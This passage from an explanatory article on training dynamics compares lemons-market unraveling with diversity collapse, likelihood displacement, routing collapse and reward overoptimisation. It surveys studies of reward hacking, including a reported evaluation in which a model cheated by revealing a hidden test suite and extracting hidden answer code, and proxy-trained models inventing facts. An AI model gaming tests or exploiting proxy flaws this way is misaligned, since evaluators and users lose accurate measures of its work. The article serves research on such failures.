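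Learners abandon the gamble here because of bad luck in a small sample, and they are less likely to abandon a better gamble. If it paid 4 points nine times in ten, only a third of the learners would ever abandon it, compared with three-quarters before. In Akerlof's market, by contrast, the owner of a better car is more likely to withdraw it. Giving up the gamble also doesn't start a cascade, because the sure option still pays 3 afterward.

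### Falling diversity in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them largely with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out that such a check gives all correct answers the same reward, so improving correctness does not determine how a model should divide its probability among them.

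In practice, the update rule for a simple policy favours the correct answer that is already common, because it multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability. Suppose a model gives correct answer A a probability of 0.6, correct answer B 0.2 and a wrong answer 0.2. The mean score is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. With a learning rate of 1, A's adjustable number rises by 0.12 and B's by only 0.04. The probabilities become 0.641 for A, 0.197 for B and 0.162 for the wrong answer, so B has lost ground despite a perfect score. If training continues in small steps until the wrong answer is down to 1 percent, A will have about 90 percent and B about 9. (The five answers in the earlier example started with equal probabilities, which hid this effect.)

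*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) measures such losses by the effective number of distinct correct solutions, which would be 2 if A and B were equally likely. In this example it falls from 1.75 to 1.34. The measure does not count probability that moves from wrong answers to correct ones, since that is successful learning. It tracks how concentrated the probability is, so it can fall even when no solution has disappeared. Here the model still gives B some probability.

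Developers more often track entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and zero when it always picks the same one. In a run that *What Broke & Why* describes, the entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a sharp early drop across many runs in which nobody intervened to prevent it. They related performance R to entropy H with the formula

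R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants that they fitted to the data. Performance improves as entropy falls, but it cannot exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. A model that has used up its entropy therefore has little left to gain from further training of the same kind.

Cui and colleagues also derived the cause. The change in entropy at each step is roughly

−Cov(log probability of an output, change in its adjustable number)

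Strengthening an output that is already likely therefore lowers entropy, while strengthening a rare one raises it. The covariance stayed mostly positive during training, so entropy kept falling. To counter this, the group limited the updates on the words with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the group's guide to running the method in an open-source training library, reports that one version raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average on seven maths benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2, and a 7-billion-parameter model's from 38.6 to 40.6.

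Later researchers dispute parts of this account. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that an unreasonable assumption distorts the entropy estimate and that the remedy may penalise words useful for exploration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) agrees that rewarded words are the main cause of the decline, but finds that the variety of training data and the limits on step size also affect it. A year after the original result, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) still describes the problem as frequent under GRPO.

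### Do models lose abilities as well as variety?

A model that always solves a problem the same way has lost variety, but it can still solve the problem. To test for lost abilities, researchers let a model try each problem many times and measure pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percent ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within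 256 attempts (pass@256) declined. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result. Making the trained model's outputs as random as the original's recovered only part of the loss, which suggests that low entropy is not the whole cause.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern but interpreted it differently. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. They argue that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256, so more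 training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but still concentrates the model's probability on fewer solutions.

Chen and colleagues also followed individual problems. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. So a fall in the total number of solvable problems does not prove that a model has learned nothing new. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on such problems requires an algorithm that can learn from failures alone. Under GRPO, eight equally wrong answers all receive rewards equal to the group mean, so they have zero advantage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by adding a few solutions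 from a teacher.

Other recent work also finds gains. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into lines of reasoning that the original model did not have. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, cites ProRL, a long training run that kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult tasks but levelled off on others. It concludes that how severe the limit is depends on the original model, the task and the length of training.

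All these tests use a fixed number of attempts, so they can show that a solution has become rare but not that it has disappeared. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the boundary of a model's ability as the problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts, which no experiment can measure directly. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure, never starting on a valid approach and starting on one but going wrong, and points out that earlier counts of final answers combined them.

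Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report that accuracy rose for a time and then dropped abruptly with five training recipes and two families of models, which looks more like a market collapse. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that training steps strengthen or weaken together. They prove that if the steps are small and accuracy has not yet collapsed, GRPO and two related methods will, with high probability, concentrate a model on one strategy. They also prove that good accuracy on varied problems requires many strategies, so this concentration continues until the model has too few.

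Their remedy has another model suggest several methods for each problem, then trains on samples of each method and penalises uneven progress. In their tests, it prevented the collapse and scored up to 13.4 percentage points higher than the alternatives. The suggested methods also give the model extra teaching, so the gain may not come entirely from preserving variety.

In these cases, a correct answer loses probability because another correct answer is more common. (Rare material disappears for a related reason when developers train new models on old models' outputs.) The model then samples the rarer answer less and so strengthens it less often, which lowers its probability further. But this does not make the remaining answers less attractive or drive out the next best one. The dominant strategy keeps gaining probability until the whole model fails.

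### Preferred answers that lose probability

Better answers can also lose probability when developers train directly on human preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the model on pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as preferred, without sampling new answers. The loss depends on the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's. If the preferred answer falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while the rejected one falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the ratio rises from 2 to 10 and the loss goes down. The total probability of all other answers, which nobody compared, rises from 0.70 to 0.89.

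*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as rewordings of the preferred one, but the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning. This happened even in tests with a single training prompt and one-word answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred and rejected answers both lost probability on test data as well as on the training pairs.

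In likelihood displacement, the answer that people chose becomes less likely during training, which only superficially resembles good cars leaving the market. One possible cause is that the preferred and rejected answers are similar. They share the model's parameters and often much of their wording, so a step that makes the rejected answer less likely can do the same to the preferred one. As long as the loss is falling, though, the rejected answer loses a larger proportion of its probability. The pairs and their labels also stay the same throughout, so one answer's decline does not change which answer is preferred in any other pair.

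### Features and units that stop learning

A model can also fail to learn something because it has already learned something else. Imagine a classifier that separates pictures of cows and camels, where the background and the animal's shape both predict the label. The training signal from a picture is proportional to the gap between 1 and the probability the model assigns to the correct label. At a probability of 0.5, the gap is 0.5. If the model learns to use the background and the probability rises to 0.99, the gap shrinks to 0.01, so the signal for learning the animal's shape is 50 times weaker.

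*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) showed that frequent features can keep a network from learning rarer ones, and named this gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated the effect with points on a plane and a network of 500 hidden units. When a straight line could not separate the two classes, the network used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard techniques for preventing overfitting made no difference.

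These are small, old experiments, but current reinforcement learning has a similar limit. If every answer in a GRPO group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing more from that problem, even if some of the reasoning is poor.

A model first learns the frequent or easy features, which may not be the ones its designers wanted, but nothing makes the most valuable features especially likely to starve. The feedback also differs from that in a market. A feature starves because another has already reduced the loss, and if that other feature stopped working, the loss would rise and the starved feature would get a gradient signal again.

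Individual units in a network can stop learning as well. Many networks use units that pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. If a unit's input is negative for every training example, its output is always zero and so is the gradient on its parameters. Researchers call such a unit dead, and it can learn again only if changes in earlier layers make its input positive. They call a unit dormant if its output is merely very low.

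*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported that dormant units build up as agents train, and that resetting them helps. Switching to units that keep a small gradient for negative inputs only slightly reduced the number of dormant units. *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that a network with many dormant units has weaker gradients overall, so dormant units may make learning harder for the rest.

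*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, leaves open whether dead units cause a network to lose its ability to learn or are only a symptom of that loss. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites evidence that the number of dead units is a poor guide to how much of this ability a network has lost. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a unit may be silent on one set of data and active on another.

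Whether a unit dies depends on the sign of its inputs, and a high learning rate can make deaths more common. Neither factor makes the most useful units especially likely to die.

### Experts that the router ignores

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain groups of parallel sub-networks called experts. A trained component called the router scores the experts for each word fragment and sends the fragment to the few with the highest scores. Only those experts process it and learn from it.

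This can start a self-reinforcing loop, in which an expert that does slightly better at first gets more text, learns more from it and then gets still more. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes how the remaining experts get too little data to learn, which wastes much of the model's capacity. Researchers call the extreme case routing collapse. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that routers do not usually learn to spread the load without help.

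The classic remedy adds a term to the loss:

α × N × Σ (share of fragments sent to expert i × average probability the router gives expert i)

Here N is the number of experts and α sets the term's strength. With four experts, the term is α if all are used equally and 4α if one gets everything. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) explains that α is hard to choose because a small value allows collapse, while a large one makes the model worse at predicting text.

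That study's alternative adjusts each expert's score when the router chooses, which helps underused experts without adding its own gradient. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found that the extra loss term made the router's internal descriptions of different experts nearly three times more similar than score adjustments did. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists two other methods in current use: limits on how much each expert may process and changes to where experts run. It also warns against treating all unevenness as collapse, since a model may benefit from experts that specialise in rare material.

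Routing collapse has the strongest feedback of the processes inside training, but the experts that lose work are the ones currently doing worse. Their quality also depends on the routing, since an expert that gets no inputs isn't trained, whereas a used car keeps its quality when its owner withdraws it from sale. Load balancing, like compulsory insurance, keeps participants in the pool. But it does so by making the router use experts it would otherwise pass over, while insurance law compels healthy people who would rather stay out.

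### Which of the five market conditions apply?

| Process | Hidden quality | Pooled price | Outside option that rises with quality | Free exit | Price that follows the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs abandoned after bad luck | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Falling diversity | Partly | Yes | No | No | In form only |
| Likelihood displacement | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gradient starvation | Partly | No | No | No | No |
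| Inactive units | No | No | No | No | No |
| Routing collapse | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Hidden quality is the feature of market unraveling that most often has a match in training. A learner has little evidence about an option it has stopped trying, and a router has little evidence about an expert it does not use. An automatic check tests whether an answer is correct but not whether the reasoning is sound, and a classifier's loss does not show which feature produced the right label.

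Falling diversity comes closest to a market because all correct answers receive the same reward. The group mean in GRPO also follows an average, but the comparison with five cars showed that it doesn't work as a price.

None of the six processes has an outside option, so these mechanisms alone don't make the best outputs drop out first. Good outputs can still disappear by chance, or because they are rare or resemble a rejected answer. Raising the reward would not bring them back the way a higher offer brings good cars back to the market, because a reward has no direct effect on an answer the model never samples. The model must first produce the answer again, so the remedies rely on wider sampling, suggested methods and solutions from a teacher.

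## How can training on a proxy lower quality when nothing leaves?

Reasoning models can lose variety even when the automatic check marks every answer correctly. Training can do more direct harm when the score itself is wrong, because some outputs get high proxy scores without being good. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model comes to produce such outputs, and reward overoptimisation when true quality rises with the proxy at first but falls as training continues. Both are cases of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

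When a simple policy is trained on a proxy, its update rule is enough to make quality rise, peak and then fall, even if no output leaves.

### How fast do the proxy and true quality change?

In that rule, an ordinary gradient step multiplies the change in each output's adjustable number by the output's probability. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change rather than the adjustable numbers. For a simple policy, this removes the probability factor, so each number changes in proportion only to the gap between its output's score and the average score.

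Let P be an output's proxy score and U its true quality. Let t be the amount of training, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, with steps small enough to treat training as continuous. Each output's probability is then proportional to

starting probability × exp(P × t)

An output with probability p gains probability at the rate p × (P − mean P). Multiplying that rate by the output's score and adding up over all outputs gives the rate of change of mean P, and the same sum with true quality gives the rate for mean U:

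rate of change of mean P = Var(P)

rate of change of mean U = Cov(P, U)

The variance of the proxy score is never negative, so the mean score keeps rising as long as the model produces outputs with different scores. The covariance between score and true quality can have either sign, so training raises quality when higher-scoring outputs tend to be better and lowers it when they tend to be worse. Because the covariance depends on the current policy, its sign can change during training even though no output's score or quality has changed.

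With the ordinary gradient, the two rates are

Σ p² × (P − mean P)² and Σ p² × (P − mean P) × (U − mean U)

The mean proxy score still cannot fall, but squaring the probabilities gives rare outputs much less influence.

The exponential formula also describes a common safeguard. Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. If the penalty has strength 1/t, the policy that maximises mean P minus the penalty has exactly the probabilities given by the formula. Stopping at t = 8 therefore gives the same policy as training to completion with a penalty of strength 0.125.

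### A poor answer, a good answer and an exploit

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. The poor answer has P = 0 and U = 0, and the model initially gives it 60 percent of the time. The good answer has P = 1 and U = 1, and the model initially gives it 39 percent of the time. The third is an exploit, meaning it scores well because of a flaw in the proxy. It has P = 1.5 and U = −1, and the model initially gives it 1 percent of the time.

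| t | Poor | Good | Exploit | Mean P | Var(P) | Mean U | Cov(P, U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 16% | 78% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 2% | 82% | 16% | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 66% | 34% | 1.17 | 0.06 | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| 8 | 0.02% | 42% | 58% | 1.29 | 0.06 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Mean U peaks at about 0.75 near t = 2.6. By t = 8, the model is worse than before training, although the mean proxy score has risen throughout.

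Under the starting policy, the proxy's correlation with true quality is 0.88, because nearly all outputs are either poor or good and the proxy ranks the good answer above the poor one. Training lowers this correlation by making the poor answer rare. Most outputs are then either the good answer or the exploit, and the proxy ranks the exploit higher.

Under the natural gradient, the exploit's initial rarity does little to delay it. The ratio of its probability to the good answer's grows by a factor of exp(0.5 × t), so the two probabilities are equal at t = 7.3. If the exploit had started ten times rarer, they would have become equal only 4.6 units later.

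After the peak, the better answers lose share, so quality and growth in share have the negative covariance that any unraveling must have under the Price equation. But the good answer declines because another answer has a higher score, and raising its score enough would immediately reverse the decline.

Under the ordinary gradient, the exploit still takes over eventually, but much later. At t = 0, the gradient raises the exploit's adjustable number at a rate of 0.011 and the good answer's at 0.232, so the exploit loses ground at first. Sampling can delay the takeover further because rare answers often go unscored. Shared parameters could speed it up, since rewarding a confident tone in common answers could also make a confident falsehood more likely. The example explains why true quality can rise and then fall, but we can't use it to predict when this will happen in a particular model.

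Training on a proxy may not improve quality even at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five outputs and two faulty proxies. One proxy overrates rare, low-quality outputs, and optimising it raises mean true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 before the reward drops to 0.40. The other proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, and optimising it lowers true reward from the start.

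Developers could catch the second kind of error by checking the reward model on the starting model's outputs, but they would probably miss the first kind. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a "hack" that has a starting probability of 2 percent. Because the hack is rare at first, the proxy stays positively correlated with true quality until training concentrates on the hack.

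*Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that a proxy that correctly ranks a large enough top share of responses, such as 40 percent, is already close to the best possible. In the three-answer example, scoring the poor answer too high, at 0.9, would slow training but do no lasting harm, as long as the proxy gave the exploit its true value of −1.

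### Overoptimisation experiments from 2022 and 2023

Tracking true quality throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90 percent of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

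They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against these proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

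best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The formulas imply that with best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

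Proxies that were larger or had more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any distance, although Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that this result might depend on their settings.

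They attributed the fall mostly to outputs unlike those the proxies had trained on, since simple bell-curve noise in the scores would shrink the gain without reversing it. Their set-up is limited because it uses a gold model in place of a person, and that model's errors may resemble those of the proxies. It also leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want. The formula for reinforcement learning breaks down near the starting point, and no simple formula fitted the proxy scores.

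Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in small artificial worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward and used blends of the two as proxies. True reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 percent of the experiments.

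Their explanation is geometric. If we describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and every reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward rises steadily. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees, both rise until the policy reaches the face. After that, the true reward may not keep rising, because the face can block the part of the movement that was raising it.

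For the three answers, the shape is a triangle with one answer at each corner. Training moves away from the poor answer's corner until that answer has almost disappeared, then along the edge from the good answer to the exploit. But the triangle weights all three answers equally, and with equal weights the angle between P and U is about 109 degrees, so the proxy is bad from the start. It looked good only because the starting policy hardly ever produced the exploit.

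Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from the geometry. Developers estimate the largest plausible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, then stop training when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It gives up reward because it stops as soon as any reward function within the angle θ of the proxy might begin to fall, even though most of the others would have kept rising. If the estimate of θ is too low, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

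Caution can lower quality in language models too. In the benchmark used by *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard method of training against the worst plausible reward reached a lower peak gold score than ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments confirm that proxy scores and true quality diverge, but true quality doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxy reward models from the same two families. The gold score, their stand-in for true quality, was the average of two larger reward models. After 600 steps, between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off, falling at most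 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. The researchers credit the KL penalty with preventing a larger decline.

The study also shows how closely a policy follows the errors of its proxy. Neither family's proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and the Llama proxy gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The researchers asked the trained models about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, companies and other things. Models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97 to 100 percent of cases, up from 83 and 95 percent before reinforcement learning. Models trained against the Llama proxy did so in 17 and 30 percent of cases, but they also left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 percent before training.

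Sycophancy hardly changed. The models' tendency to adopt a user's wrong suggestions stayed within 9 percentage points of where it began, and the proxies scored answers roughly the same whether or not they adopted one. This fits the covariance rule, which applies to any feature of an output, not just quality. A behaviour becomes more common at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy score, so training does not directly spread a behaviour that the proxy neither rewards nor penalises.

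These were small models, and the gold score came from another reward model, although Wang and colleagues checked it against separate language-model judges. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar degradation in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. It also describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when developers used them to train policies. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work in training.

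With the most capable models, it can be hard to tell how much of a test result reflects the skill the test is meant to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

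| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. The post does not trace the cheating to a particular flaw in OpenAI's training, and METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The result therefore doesn't measure overoptimisation, but it does show the scale of the problem for anyone who uses task success as a proxy, because training that counted the cheating attempts as successes would reinforce them.

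### A falling price and a rising proxy

Average quality falls in both a lemons market and a drifting model, but the market price falls with it while the model's proxy score rises. Car buyers lower their offers as quality falls because they would otherwise lose money. In the three-answer example, mean quality falls from 0.75 at its peak to −0.17 at t = 8, while the mean proxy score rises from 0.94 to 1.29. Training has no equivalent of the buyer's loss when a score exceeds an output's true quality, so nothing in the training program corrects the score.

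Because of this difference, a fixed price stops a car market from unraveling further after the first departures, but quality can keep falling during training on a fixed, faulty proxy.

Drift caused by training on a proxy can also go unnoticed for longer than a market's unraveling. At Harvard, rising premiums were a warning that the health plan was collapsing, but developers who watch only the proxy see steady progress. To detect the drift, they need a separate measure of true quality, such as expert review or a test not used in training.

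### Multitask moral hazard

Economists have a closer model for this problem than the market for lemons. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills in the tests. (Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.)

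They show that an employer may do best with no performance pay at all. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and cares about both punctuality, which she can measure, and careful work, which she cannot. For a fixed fee, the builder is content to work a certain number of hours, and he will divide them as she asks because he doesn't mind how they are spent. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour spent on care, so he puts all his time into speed. If the job is worthless without some care, the homeowner does best to offer no bonus.

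This result depends on the two tasks competing for the same hours. If one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured one can improve both. A policy's probabilities likewise have to sum to 1, so one output can become more likely only if others become less likely. Early in the three-answer example, the good answer takes probability mostly from the poor one, and rewarding the proxy raises true quality. Later the exploit takes probability from the good answer. Giving every output the same score is equivalent to a fixed fee, since it makes the variance of the scores zero and stops training. A strong KL penalty or stopping early is more like a small bonus.

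Teaching to the test and training on a proxy both involve hidden action, not hidden type. The teachers in the example stay at the school with the same talents, but their behaviour shifts towards the test. Similarly, a single model remains in place throughout training while its behaviour changes. The comparison is limited because a teacher weighs her pay against her effort and could resign, whereas a training program changes a model's parameters.

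Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. They assume that an AI system spreads limited effort over several aspects of quality, that extra effort has diminishing returns, and that the system behaves as if it maximised a mixture of true quality and the evaluation score. They prove that any aspects the evaluation leaves out get too little effort.

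Suppose a model divides its effort between two equally valuable aspects of its output, the quality of each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only the first. An even split maximizes total quality. If training rewards an equal mix of evaluation score and true quality, the model spends 80 percent of its effort on the first aspect and 20 percent on the second, and total quality is about 5 percent below the maximum. If the evaluation score makes up 90 percent of the mix, the second aspect gets about 1 percent of the effort and total quality is about 23 percent below the maximum.

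Wang and Huang claim that reward hacking is unavoidable under any finite evaluation, which is more than their proof supports. They argue that a single overall score necessarily loses most of the information about quality. But true quality is itself a single number in their model, so a score equal to that number would cause no distortion, however many aspects it combined. Their result does hold when an evaluation ignores an aspect of quality altogether, and the proxies in the Qwen and Llama experiments largely ignored factual accuracy. Wang and Huang report no experiments of their own.

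In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied proxies that depend on only some of the attributes that matter for true quality. They proved that optimising such a proxy can, under certain assumptions, be arbitrarily bad, as Karwowski and colleagues summarise the theorem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton add that the unbounded loss does not depend on the method of optimisation.

A simple example, separate from the theorem's model, shows why assumptions are necessary. Let x be a measured attribute and y an omitted one, with x + y = 1 because both draw on the same resource. Let true quality be −exp(−x) − exp(−y), so that each additional unit of either attribute is worth less than the last. Raising x from 0 to 0.5 improves true quality from −1.37 to −1.21, but raising it to 2 lowers quality to −2.85, and raising it to 4 lowers quality to −20.1. Quality falls without limit as x increases further.

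The loss in the illustration is unbounded because x and y draw on the same resource and y can fall below 0. If they drew on separate resources, a higher x would do no harm. If y could not fall below 0, x would stop at 1 and true quality would end where it began, at −1.37. A policy with a fixed list of outputs has a similar floor, because its mean quality cannot fall below that of its worst output. In the three-answer example, that floor is −1. Proxy-driven drift can therefore be severe without being unlimited, and its severity depends on the worst output the model can produce that still scores well on the proxy.

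### Can an updated reward model supply the missing correction?

Developers can update a proxy by collecting new human judgements on the model's current outputs and retraining the reward model, much as buyers in a lemons market revise their offers. If the drift can continue because there is no price correction, regular updates might seem to restore that correction.

However, the kind of correction that car buyers make would not help here, because it lowers the price of every car equally. At t = 8 in the three-answer example, the mean proxy score is 1.46 too high. Subtracting 1.46 from every score would make the average right, but the exploit would still score 0.5 more than the good answer, so training would continue as before.

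Updating the reward model helps when it changes the scores of particular outputs relative to each other. If developers discovered the exploit at t = 4 and the new reward model scored it at −1, two more units of training would raise mean quality from 0.67 to 0.99. Such an update is more like an inspection that gives each car its own price than a fall in the pooled price. It reveals hidden quality, and it requires someone who can recognise the exploit as bad.

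There may also be other exploits. Suppose a second one has the same true quality, a proxy score of 1.4 and a starting probability of 0.01 percent. It would be almost invisible at the time of the update, but without another correction it would become as common as the good answer at about t = 21.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate how much updating the reward model could help. If developers train k reward models in turn and cover an equal part of the distance d with each, the final gold score is β × d × log k higher than with a single model. Going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from two to four. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites later work in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, but each round helped less than the one before.

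In another recent experiment, the benefit of each update was short-lived. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a proxy to predict a stronger expert model's scores and updated it during training. The updates restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but overoptimisation occurred within 200 steps in every round. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust, so better information can matter more than more frequent updates. In the Qwen and Llama experiments, increasing the reward models' training data from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs cut the share of unmatched proxy gain under best-of-64 sampling from 42 to 17 percent.

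Wang, Du and colleagues also tested audits, which add some information about true quality to training while keeping the proxy. In an audit, the program gives an output its gold score instead of its proxy score and subtracts a fine if the proxy score was far too high. They compared rare audits with large fines to frequent audits with small ones, keeping the expected fine the same, and had language models judge how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

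| Training condition | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Penalty on long answers | 60.4% |
| Lower of two proxies' scores | 61.4% |
| No audits | 66.6% |
| Random audits of 2% of outputs, large fines | 67.2% |
| Random audits of 20% of outputs, small fines | 71.4% |
| Audits of outputs on which two proxies disagree | 73.1% |

Frequent audits helped, while two common general-purpose remedies did worse than no audits. The researchers attribute part of the difference between frequent and rare audits to noise, because a few very large fines can dominate a training step.

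Targeted audits did best overall, but they relied on a fixed threshold. The program audited an output when one proxy scored it above the other by more than a set amount, chosen to catch 5 percent of the starting model's outputs. As the policy changed, the proxies disagreed more and the share of outputs audited rose to 8.2 percent, which added to the auditing work. Under targeted audits, 3.7 percent more outputs than expected fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1 percent under random audits. The uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that training had begun to favour outputs that narrowly escape an audit.

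## When does variability in scores decide what training favours?

When a simple policy is trained with the natural gradient, its mean proxy score rises at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, so a reward model that spreads its scores widely trains the policy faster. Scores can also vary because the reward model makes errors, and selection for high scores then favours outputs with errors that happen to raise their scores. Noise in the gradient is a separate source of variability, and it affects which parts of a network survive training.

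Low variance in the scores only slows the rise in true quality. Errors in the scores prevent some of the possible improvement, and can lower true quality if they favour worse outputs. Gradient noise stops a network from learning weak patterns, which often helps.

### Training speed

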